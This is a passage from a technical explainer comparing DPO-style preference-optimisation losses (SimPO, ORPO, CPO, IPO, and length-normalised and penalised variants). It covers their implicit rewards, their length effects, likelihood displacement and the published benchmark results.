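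Clipped margins also can't always fit three responses at once. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the reference margins are −3 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −2 for A over C. Clipping each pair in this order gives target margins of 1, 2 and 2. But any policy's margin for A over C must equal the sum of its other two margins, and the first two targets add up to 3, so even with unlimited data the policy would have to compromise between the targets.

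## What is the reward once the reference model is removed or log-probabilities are averaged over length?

HyPO ignores the reference model when that model favours the rejected response. Several other losses leave it out of every pair. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed simple preference optimization (SimPO), which minimises the average of

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

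where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a fixed positive margin. The reward in this loss is β times a response's average log-probability per token.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, use total log-probabilities to train translation models. Their loss is

−log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) ) − log π(y_w|x).

The first term of the CPO loss is the DPO loss without π_ref, and the second is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. Yang and colleagues' constrained method is also called CPO but is unrelated.

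Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds to the supervised loss on y_w a second term,

−λ log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) ),

where odds(y|x) = P(y|x)/(1 − P(y|x)) and P(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

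Both changes predate these papers. According to the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues, the earlier methods SLiC-HF and RRHF rank responses without a reference model, SLiC-HF by total log-probability and RRHF by average log-probability.

### The reasons for dropping it

All three papers cite the time and memory that a reference model requires as a reason to remove it. In Meng and colleagues' test, SimPO took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than an ordinary DPO implementation. But the reference model never changes during ordinary DPO training, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, as Lambert describes. The reference model then takes up no memory during training, and the only extra time is for one pass through the data.

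Meng and colleagues mainly argue that DPO trains a quantity that the model doesn't use to generate text. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Even among pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, average log-probability ranked almost half incorrectly.

Hong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, and the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose as well. They argue that a mild penalty on rejected responses during fine-tuning corrects this and makes a separate preference stage and its reference model unnecessary.

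Xu and colleagues offer a theorem. If the reference is the ideal policy, meaning the one that generates the preferred responses, then the DPO loss plus a constant is never larger than the loss without a reference. Minimising the reference-free loss therefore minimises an upper bound on the DPO loss. This is an odd use of the reference, which in RLHF is the starting point and not the goal. The bound is also too general to justify the choice. For any reference model at all,

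(DPO loss) + (average of β log π_ref(y_l|x)) ≤ (reference-free loss),

simply because probabilities never exceed one. The inequality gives no reason to think that the two losses have similar minimisers.

### A uniform reference

The reference-free logistic loss does have an exact interpretation. Suppose a reference model gives each of N possible responses the same probability, 1/N. The implicit reward is then β log π(y|x) + β log N, and the second term cancels within a pair. What remains is the first term of Xu and colleagues' loss. The divergence from a uniform reference is log N minus the policy's entropy, so the RLHF objective becomes

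(average of r(x,y) over responses from π) + β × (entropy of π) − β log N.

Removing the reference model replaces the penalty for leaving the SFT model with a bonus for spreading probability widely. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to exp(r(x,y)/β).

The table compares the two optima in the three-response example, where the true rewards are 1 apart and β = 1. The last two columns use the usual implicit reward, with the original reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

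| Loss | A | B | C | Implicit reward of A minus B | Implicit reward of B minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 | 1 | 1 |
| Reference-free | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The reference-free policy has learned the right rewards, but the usual formula understates the gaps between them by β times the reference margin, which is 0.51 for A over B and 0.41 for B over C. Calculating the reward as β log π(y|x) instead gives gaps of exactly 1. For the DPO policy, the same calculation gives gaps of 1.51 and 1.41.

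In this example, the reference-free policy is nearly as good as the optimum. It scores 0.507 on the original RLHF objective, compared with 0.550 for the optimum and 0.300 for the unchanged reference model. But all three responses in the example are sensible, and a real reference model also keeps the policy from writing nonsense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about e¹⁰⁸² strings of 100 tokens. If e¹⁰⁰ of them are sensible responses to the prompt, a policy with a uniform reference would write nonsense more than half the time unless sensible text had a reward advantage of at least 982β. At β = 0.1, the required advantage is 98, whereas an advantage of 5 is enough for labellers to choose the better response 99% of the time.

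If responses can have any length, no uniform distribution over them exists. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) makes a related objection to the DPO paper's proof, which assumes that Z(x) exists. With a proper reference model, Z(x) is finite if the reward is bounded. Without one, the sum over infinitely many strings diverges unless the reward falls fast enough with length.

SimPO's models stayed coherent without a penalty for diverging from the SFT model. Meng and colleagues found that the divergence remained reasonably small, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. They acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. In effect, the SFT model still acts as a reference because training starts there and stops early, but β alone no longer controls how close the trained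 model stays to it. Yuan and colleagues object to reference-free losses because they give up a signal that stabilises training.

### Averaging over length

Without the reference model, a reward based on summed log-probabilities favours shorter responses. If two responses of 20 and 100 tokens both have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, their totals are −10 and −50. At the start of DPO training, the reference gives the same totals, so both implicit rewards are zero. Without the reference and with β = 0.1, the rewards are −1 and −5, which gives the shorter response a 98% predicted probability of being preferred. If labellers preferred the longer one, training has to raise its probability enormously to compensate.

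SimPO's averaging gives both responses a reward of −0.5β. The table shows how length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 changed when Meng and colleagues removed the averaging.

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |

Without averaging, the model wrote long, repetitive text. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for SimPO and 0.59 for DPO. DPO's lower figure fits the calculation above, in which subtracting the reference's log-probability removes much of the effect of length. Contrastive Preference Optimization uses total log-probabilities without a reference, and in the same experiments its responses were about 50% longer than SimPO's. The problem may matter less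 in translation, where the source sentence largely determines the length.

Averaging changes what the policy optimises. If r(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x), then

π(y|x) = exp( |y| r(x,y)/β ).

This policy is optimal for the reward |y| r(x,y), which is r multiplied by length, with an entropy bonus of weight β, whereas the loss fits r itself to the labellers' choices. The two example responses have equal rewards, yet the model is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, times as likely to write the short one. That need not make its answers short, because there are far more possible responses of 100 tokens than of 20.

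The offset also stops being harmless, because adding a constant c to r for every response to a prompt now adds c|y| to the total reward, a bonus or penalty for every token. The requirement that probabilities add up to one determines c. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, of 20 and 100 tokens, and labellers are evenly split between them. Without its margin, SimPO's loss is lowest when the two responses have equal average log-probabilities, which happens only when the short one has probability 75.5% and the long one 24.5%. DPO would give 50% to each if the reference model did.

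The same thing happens in the three-response example if A has 40 tokens, B and C have 20 each, and β is 20, which keeps β/|y| at 1 for B and C. A's probability falls from 0.665 to 0.608, although the labellers choose as before and SimPO's rewards are still 1 apart.

These results weaken the claim that averaging matches how models generate text. Averaging matches beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by average log-probability. But when a model samples one token at a time, the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, with no adjustment for length.

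The division by length also makes SimPO's β hard to compare with DPO's. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5. If both responses are 250 tokens long, a β of 2.5 has the same effect as a β of 0.01 applied to total log-probabilities, the value with which the previous section's Mistral model did best under DPO. If both are 50 tokens long, a β of 2.5 corresponds to 0.05.

ORPO's score also ignores length. An average log-probability of −0.5 gives P = 0.607 and odds of 1.54, whether the response has 20 tokens or 100. Hong and colleagues explain odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to write the response than not to write it. That would be true if the odds were computed from the response's full probability, which here is e⁻¹⁰ for 20 tokens and e⁻⁵⁰ for 100.

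The supervised terms in ORPO and Contrastive Preference Optimization make the learned score even less like a Bradley–Terry reward. With a small λ, ORPO mostly imitates the preferred responses, and how often each kind of response appears among them depends on which pairs the dataset contains as well as on what people like.

### SimPO's fixed margin

Meng and colleagues present γ as part of the choice model, so the chance that labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ becomes σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − γ). If the rewards are equal and γ = 1, this chance is 27%. The chance that they prefer y₂ to y₁ is also 27%, which leaves 46% unaccounted for.

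It is better to think of SimPO's γ as a safety margin than as a home advantage, which the SimPO paper notes is statisticians' name for such a term. In sport, the home team is known before the match, but SimPO applies γ after the choice, always against the response that won. Safety margins of this kind are used in training classifiers, where the aim is to separate two classes clearly, not to estimate probabilities.

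As a result, γ increases the learned reward gaps unevenly. With γ = 1, if labellers split 73% to 27% on a pair, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.65 instead of 1. For an 88% preference the best gap is 2.88 instead of 2, and for an even split it is still zero. In the three-response example, the best gaps for A over B and B over C add up to 3.30, but the best gap for A over C is 2.88, so no policy can meet all three.

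Increasing the margin γ improved the ranking of held-out pairs in Meng and colleagues' experiments, but the win rate rose and then fell, and the log-probability of preferred responses declined. In the table above, the margin accounts for 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO with the base model, and 1.2 points of its 5.3-point lead with the instruct model.

### Sums and averages in the TRL library

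Whether code adds up log-probabilities or averages them can matter more than the choice of loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO, minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is the preferred response's log-ratio log(π/π_ref) minus the rejected one's. As Meng and colleagues print the formula, h contains totals. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for version 0.9.4 of TRL, the IPO loss is instead "averaged over log-likelihoods of the completion", and the documentation attributes this to the IPO paper.

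At β = 0.1 the target for h is 5. With total log-probabilities, training stops when the odds in favour of the preferred response are e⁵, or 148, times what they were under the reference. With averaged log-probabilities and two responses of 200 tokens, the target is 5 per token, or 1,000 in total. The policy can never get close to this, so the loss no longer limits how far it moves. To recover the original target, a developer would have to set β to 20. Someone who copies a value of β from a paper therefore needs to know which version the code uses. Hugging Face's current documentation no longer includes the sentence about averaging and does not specify either version, so users have to check the code.

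The current library also offers a length-normalised DPO loss under the name "sigmoid_norm". Hugging Face credits the idea to SimPO, but this version keeps the reference model. Its reward is

(β/|y|) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Tülu 3's developers trained their models with a loss of this kind. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* found that length-normalised DPO was more stable than ordinary DPO across hyperparameters and shortened the average response.

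Normalising DPO in this way stops the partition function from cancelling when the responses differ in length. At the RLHF optimum, the normalised reward is (r(x,y) − β log Z(x))/|y|, so each response's β log Z(x) is divided by a different length. Suppose two responses of 20 and 100 tokens both have a true reward of 1, and β log Z(x) is 0.55 as in the three-response example. Their normalised rewards are 0.0225 and 0.0045, so the shorter one scores higher. If both had a true reward of 0, they would get −0.0275 and −0.0055, and the longer one would score higher. Dividing by length moves the scores of long responses closer to zero, whether the responses are good or bad.

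DMPO, the method for agents described earlier, divides by a function of length so that the constants cancel. This works because each step contributes its own constant. A single response contributes only one, so dividing by length makes the constants for the two responses unequal when their lengths differ.

### Scoring responses with and without the reference

People also use DPO-trained models to score other models' responses. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists them as one of three families of reward model, alongside models that output a number and language models that judge responses in text. Scoring without the reference model would take less compute, since only one model would have to run. But for a policy trained with DPO, scoring by probability alone adds β times the reference margin to the implicit reward gap. With the spread of reference margins that Yang and colleagues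 measured, this extra term has a standard deviation of 4.7 at β = 0.1 and 0.47 at β = 0.01, compared with reward gaps of 1 between neighbours in the three-response example.

This is why Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral model, at β = 0.1, ranked most held-out pairs correctly by implicit reward but did no better than chance when ranking them by probability. It also explains why the two measures were much closer at β = 0.005. Most of the apparent failure to learn preferences at β = 0.1 therefore comes from computing the reward with the wrong formula, though the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability in many pairs.

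If a model was trained without a reference model, its reward should be computed without one. The SimPO loss fits a response's average log-probability per token, so subtracting the SFT model's log-probabilities gives only the change since training began. When Meng and colleagues scored each model by the reward in its own loss, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly than DPO.

Anyone who reads a reward from a trained model therefore needs to know which loss and which β produced it. This matters even more for an audit like the one by Zang and colleagues, which measures how far a model's confidence σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) falls when, for example, a prompt contains typos. Unlike a ranking, which depends only on the sign of the reward gap, confidence also depends on the gap's size, which γ and length averaging both change.

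### Comparisons under equal tuning

In Meng and colleagues' own experiments with the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, SimPO scored 44.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3 for DPO, 28.9 for Contrastive Preference Optimization and 28.5 for ORPO. They tuned every method, but some losses have fewer settings to tune than others.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues removed that difference in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025). They gave ORPO and a related method, ASFT, their own β and a separate SFT stage, then tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight losses. They divided the losses into pairwise ones, which depend on the gap between two scores, and pointwise ones, which separately raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's. They count Cal-DPO as pointwise, though it also contains a pairwise term.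 The table gives win rates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on summarization and an 8-billion-parameter one on Arena-Hard.

| Loss | Type | Uses a reference | Summaries | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | Yes | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | Yes | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | No | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | No | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | Yes | 92.6 | 17.3 |
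| NCA | Pointwise | Yes | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | Yes | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | No | 87.2 | 13.5 |

In these results, losses closer to the RLHF derivation did not consistently do better. DPO follows the derivation most closely, but ORPO, whose odds ratio has no such derivation, did at least as well on Arena-Hard. The differences among the pairwise losses are about as large as the uncertainty in each score, roughly two points either way. Three of the pointwise losses use DPO's log-ratio and a reference model but did worse than SimPO and ORPO.

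The cancellation of the offset is one part of the derivation that does seem to matter. As a group, the four pairwise losses outperformed the four pointwise losses on every measure for the 8-billion-parameter model. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, only this one gives so large a difference. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B, but results with the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

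Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the network's capacity. Shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. A pointwise method therefore uses capacity to fit each prompt's average score, which leaves less for ranking difficult pairs. They expect this to matter only for tasks of medium difficulty, because easy tasks leave capacity to spare and on hard tasks neither type of method has enough. Small controlled experiments support the explanation, but they proposed it partly to account for the pattern in their main results, and all the training used fixed datasets.

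The experiments count against ORPO's original rationale. On UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ORPO in one stage scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 24.1, close to DPO's 23.4, when it was fine-tuned separately first and then trained with only the odds-ratio term. Keeping the supervised term in the second stage reduced the score to 13.4, which may explain ORPO's poor results in Meng and colleagues' comparison.

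The reference model may still help when the starting model has had little fine-tuning. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 1% to 5% of the SFT data, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods. With about 10% of the data, though, all the methods reached at least 95% of the score they got with the full set.

Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. Meng and colleagues' results support this. Switching from DPO to SimPO added 3.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 4.4 for the instruct version. Switching from the base setup to the instruct setup, which had a better starting model and preference pairs written by that model, added 22.1 points for DPO and 22.7 for SimPO.

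## Why can a model satisfy the loss and still move probability to responses nobody compared?

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the reference model. The data contain one comparison, in which B was preferred to A. The table shows two policies that have the same DPO loss when β = 1.

| A | B | C | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Implicit reward of C | Divergence from the reference |
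|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.196 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 | −3.00 | −1.61 | 1.12 | 0.874 |

Both policies write B three times as often as A, so B's implicit reward is 1.39 higher than A's and the loss is 0.223 in both cases. If many labellers had compared the pair and 80% had chosen B, both policies would minimise the loss. But the first policy writes C 20% of the time, and the second writes it 92% of the time.

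The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) point out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying both probabilities by the same number therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Here both are multiplied by 0.1, and the probability removed from A and B goes to C. The divergence penalty does not prevent this because it is not part of DPO's loss.

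Each policy is also the RLHF optimum for a reward that fits the comparison. C's reward is 0.29 higher than A's for the first policy and 4.12 higher for the second. Adding a constant to C's reward alone changes the optimal policy, unlike adding the same constant to all three rewards, but that constant can't be determined by comparing A with B.

DPO trains only on A and B, and a separate reward model has the same gap in its data. But the reward model has to give C a score, and the reinforcement-learning stage samples responses from the policy, so it applies the penalty to C once the policy starts generating it.

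### What complete comparisons would settle

Comparing C with A or B often enough to measure a preference rate would fix a second ratio. The two ratios would determine all three probabilities, since the probabilities must add up to one. In general, determining the probabilities of N responses requires at least N − 1 compared pairs, and the pairs must connect every response to every other, directly or through a chain of comparisons.

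Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that IPO has a unique best policy if the model that wrote the pairs can produce exactly the same responses as the reference model. In their appendix's counterexample, there are three possible responses but the pairs contain only two, and infinitely many policies minimize the loss.

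Real datasets are much closer to the counterexample, and often have one compared pair for a prompt with 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses. This is why the performance guarantees for DPO in the first section require broad coverage.

With so little data, the outcome depends on where training starts and how updating the network for one response affects the others. If the policy were a lookup table with a separate score for each response, each gradient step would raise B's score, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Training from the reference until B was three times as likely as A would give probabilities of 0.182 for A, 0.545 for B and 0.273 for C. C's probability would hardly change, and the preferred response, B, would always gain. In a language model, the same parameters affect every response, so C's probability may change substantially and B's may fall.

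### When preferred responses become less likely

Several research groups noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

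Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, the number of training examples, long responses or the initial fine-tuning. To test these, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and its lowest value during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

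| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Before | Lowest | Tokens with other meanings that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 | 0.27 | |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 | 0.77 | |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 | 0.03 | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", probability moved mainly to other spellings of "yes", such as the token with a space in front. But when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, much of it moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. The same happened in base models without prior fine-tuning and with the IPO loss, so the effect does not require any of the causes proposed earlier.

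This happens because of how the last layer computes token probabilities. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and each token also has a vector, the unembedding. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, which determines its probability. To separate the preferred token from the rejected one, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the difference between their unembeddings. This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

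Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, which measures agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" is 1 higher than "Never", so training the model to prefer "No" moves the hidden embedding towards agreement. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, moving the embedding by 2 changes them to 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 8.5 to 63, as the loss requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

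For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let s_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and s_l the sum along the rejected one. The score is

s_w · s_l − ||s_w||²,

and a high score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters and replaces some coefficients with 1, so it needed an experimental check. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and ran DPO separately on groups of 512. The higher a group's score, the more its preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which other researchers had proposed as a predictor, was not informative.

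### Safety training that made models less safe

Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote its own pair of responses to each request, as the DPO paper recommends, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a compliant response, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same type.

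Gemma and Llama were already fairly safe, and in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop. Training on each model's own responses did not prevent it, because two samples per prompt cover very few of the responses a model could give.

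Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rates instead. These pairs mostly contrasted a refusal with a harmful response. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is usually benign in general instruction following, because DPO has often improved performance there.

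### Penalising a change in the pair's total probability

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, try to stop probability from leaving the pair. Their basic penalty is

λ (log[ (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x)) ])².

In the opening example, the reference gives A and B a total probability of 0.7. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.02 for the policy that writes C 20% of the time and 4.70 for the one that writes it 92% of the time. The penalty is zero when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.175, 0.525 and 0.3. B is again three times as likely as A, and C keeps its original probability.

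Im and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same three starting probabilities, but one step in their account needs correcting. In their illustration, DPO lowers the likelihoods of A and B and leaves C's unchanged, and C's probability rises only because the total has shrunk. A language model ends in a softmax, which makes its probabilities add up to one at every step, as the paper notes in its next section. At each step, C therefore has to gain exactly the total that A and B lose. This shift can happen because the comparison doesn't determine how much probability A and B should have in total. A drifting partition function can't be the cause, because the partition function of the implicit reward equals one for any policy.

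Keeping a pair's total fixed is a reasonable default when the data include no comparisons with C, but RLHF theory doesn't require it. If the data contained all three pairs, every pair's total could stay fixed only if the policy remained identical to the reference model. The penalty would then work against information from the comparisons, and λ would determine the tradeoff between the two.

In training, Im and colleagues replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because whole-response probabilities are tiny and sensitive to length. These means don't sum to one across all responses. If the preferred response's mean rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the rejected one's falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the penalty is zero because their sum is unchanged. But if the preferred response has 200 tokens, its whole-response probability has grown by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³.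 In practice, the penalty stabilises typical token probabilities rather than the pair's share of total probability.

Im and colleagues also examined which tokens account for the displacement. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each response had typically lost about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, 4.9% of tokens lost more than 2, and the figures in the appendix imply that these outliers account for 68% of the net fall in log-probability. Selecting the lowest values inflates their share, but a normal distribution with the same mean and spread would give only about 41%. Full stops, line breaks and "the" were among the most common outliers. This concentration may explain why DPO can improve a model's writing while lowering the probability of good responses.

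With the penalty, the worst losses on Llama became much smaller and the preferred responses kept roughly their original likelihood. On Mistral, the outliers became more extreme, and their average change went from −4.1 to −6.0, though that run also used three times the learning rate.

The next table compares DPO and SimPO with their penalised versions, N-DPO and N-SimPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates. The last two columns give the average change from the starting model, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

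| Model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, original | AlpacaEval 2, penalised | Other tests, original | Other tests, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 23.7 | 25.5 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 26.3 | 26.1 | −3.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 21.7 | 25.0 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SimPO | 26.7 | 25.5 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| OLMo 7B | DPO | 9.0 | 9.9 | −1.6 | +0.7 |
| OLMo 7B | SimPO | 5.2 | 8.7 | −0.7 | −4.8 |

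N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models, while the results for SimPO were mixed. The relative gain on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama is 15%, although the abstract gives more than 20%. Unlike DPO, N-DPO also averages the log-ratios over length. When Im and colleagues kept the averaging and removed only the penalty, the scores fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points. N-DPO with Llama scored 29.4 in that comparison but 25.0 in the main results, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

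A simpler remedy is to add a term that keeps raising the probability of the preferred response. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines such a term with a penalty on very unlikely tokens in the rejected response, and reports better results than DPO and SimPO on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the opening example, this term would favour the policy that writes B 60% of the time, but it would also keep raising B's probability and lowering C's. Results for this approach vary widely. In Im and colleagues' experiments, DPO with a supervised term scored 4.1 on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama, far below DPO alone, but with Mistral it gave the largest improvement on the other tests.

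### When every recorded choice agrees

The ratio between A and B has been finite so far. But if B wins every recorded comparison, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, as the first section explained, and it remains infinite when divided by β. Azar and colleagues note that this can easily happen by chance. If 80% of people prefer B, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy minimises the DPO loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response more than zero. The result assumes that each pair has one label, no response appears in two pairs, and the policy can adjust each response separately. If A was rejected, B was preferred and C was never compared, probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.999 give the same loss as 0, 0.7 and 0.3.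 β can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot rule it out.

Azar and colleagues trace the infinite gap to the scale on which DPO measures preferences. They define a family of objectives that maximise the average of Ψ(p) minus β times the divergence from the reference, where p is the chance that a response from the policy beats one from the model that generated the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Raising p from 99% to 99.9% then increases Ψ by 2.31, while raising it from 50% to 60% increases Ψ by only 0.41, and Ψ grows without bound as p approaches 100%.

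IPO uses Ψ(p) = p instead. The reward is then simply a response's average win rate, which can't exceed 1, and the optimal policy satisfies

βh = (win rate of the first response) − (win rate of the second),

where h is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. The loss can use recorded choices in place of unknown win rates. Each comparison counts once in each direction, with a target for h of 1/β from the winner's side and 0 from the loser's. Up to a constant, the two squared errors combine into the IPO loss from the previous section, which has a target of 1/(2β) for h.

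IPO's target is finite even when the labels are unanimous. If a reference model gives two responses equal probability and everyone prefers the first, IPO's optimal policy produces the first 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy produces it 100% of the time at any β. Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference by training policies with three possible responses, but they did not test language models. On language models, as the previous section showed, IPO and DPO scored almost the same after equal tuning.

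IPO's implicit reward is a win rate, not a Bradley–Terry reward, even with unlimited data. In the first section's example, where the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1 and the reference model generates the pairs, the win rates are 0.645, 0.431 and 0.240. IPO's implicit rewards are therefore 0.215 and 0.190 apart, whereas DPO's are 1 apart. A different source of pairs would change IPO's values.

Fisch and colleagues point out that IPO's fixed target can also reduce the separation between two responses when the evidence for preferring one of them gets stronger. If, in the data, B beats A and C beats B, IPO separates C from A by 1/β in log-ratio. Adding a comparison in which C beats A reduces the separation to 2/(3β), because the new pair has a target of only 1/(2β).

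IPO keeps β effective for the pairs in the data, but its loss also depends only on a ratio, so it does not determine C's probability if nobody has compared C. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection.

### A stronger penalty for large increases

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting, and add a chi-squared divergence. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO. If the penalty is β KL(π||π_ref) + (β/2) χ²(π||π_ref), the algebra of the first section gives

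r(x,y) = β( log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + (a term that depends only on the prompt).

The last term cancels within a pair, so the loss is the same as DPO's except that the ratio is added to its logarithm. This matters most when a response's probability increases a lot. If r/β exceeds the prompt's term by 10, the KL penalty alone allows a response to become 22,026 times as likely as before, while the combined penalty allows it to become 7.9 times as likely.

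Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed depends on single-policy concentrability, meaning how well the data cover the one policy that the trained model should match, rather than every policy that training might reach. This guarantee is useful if the data represent good responses well, but it provides no information about the quality of a response that nobody compared. In the opening example, if 80% of labellers choose B, many policies still minimise the new loss, including some that almost always write C.

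### Learning from a reward model's scores

Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model. Their distillation method first fits a reward model r to the comparisons, then trains the policy to reproduce its score differences by minimising the average of

(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − βh)².

The partition function cancels as in DPO. The targets are finite because a trained network's outputs are finite, although a reward model fitted to unanimous labels would also push its scores apart with enough training. Fisch and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss gives the RLHF optimum for r if the training pairs cover every possible response. DPO has the same coverage condition, but distillation doesn't need a human label for each pair. A developer could sample C from the reference model, score it with the reward model and add it to the data. The policy would then depend on whether that score is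 right.

To allow for errors in the reward model, they also propose a pessimistic version, which seeks the policy with the best worst-case improvement over the reference model across a set of plausible reward models. If the set includes all weighted averages of its members, this policy is the RLHF optimum for one of them, namely the optimum with the smallest forward KL divergence KL(π_ref||π). They state the theorem for finite sets, where it doesn't always hold. For example, if the set consists of a reward and its negative, the pessimistic policy is the reference model, which is optimal for neither.

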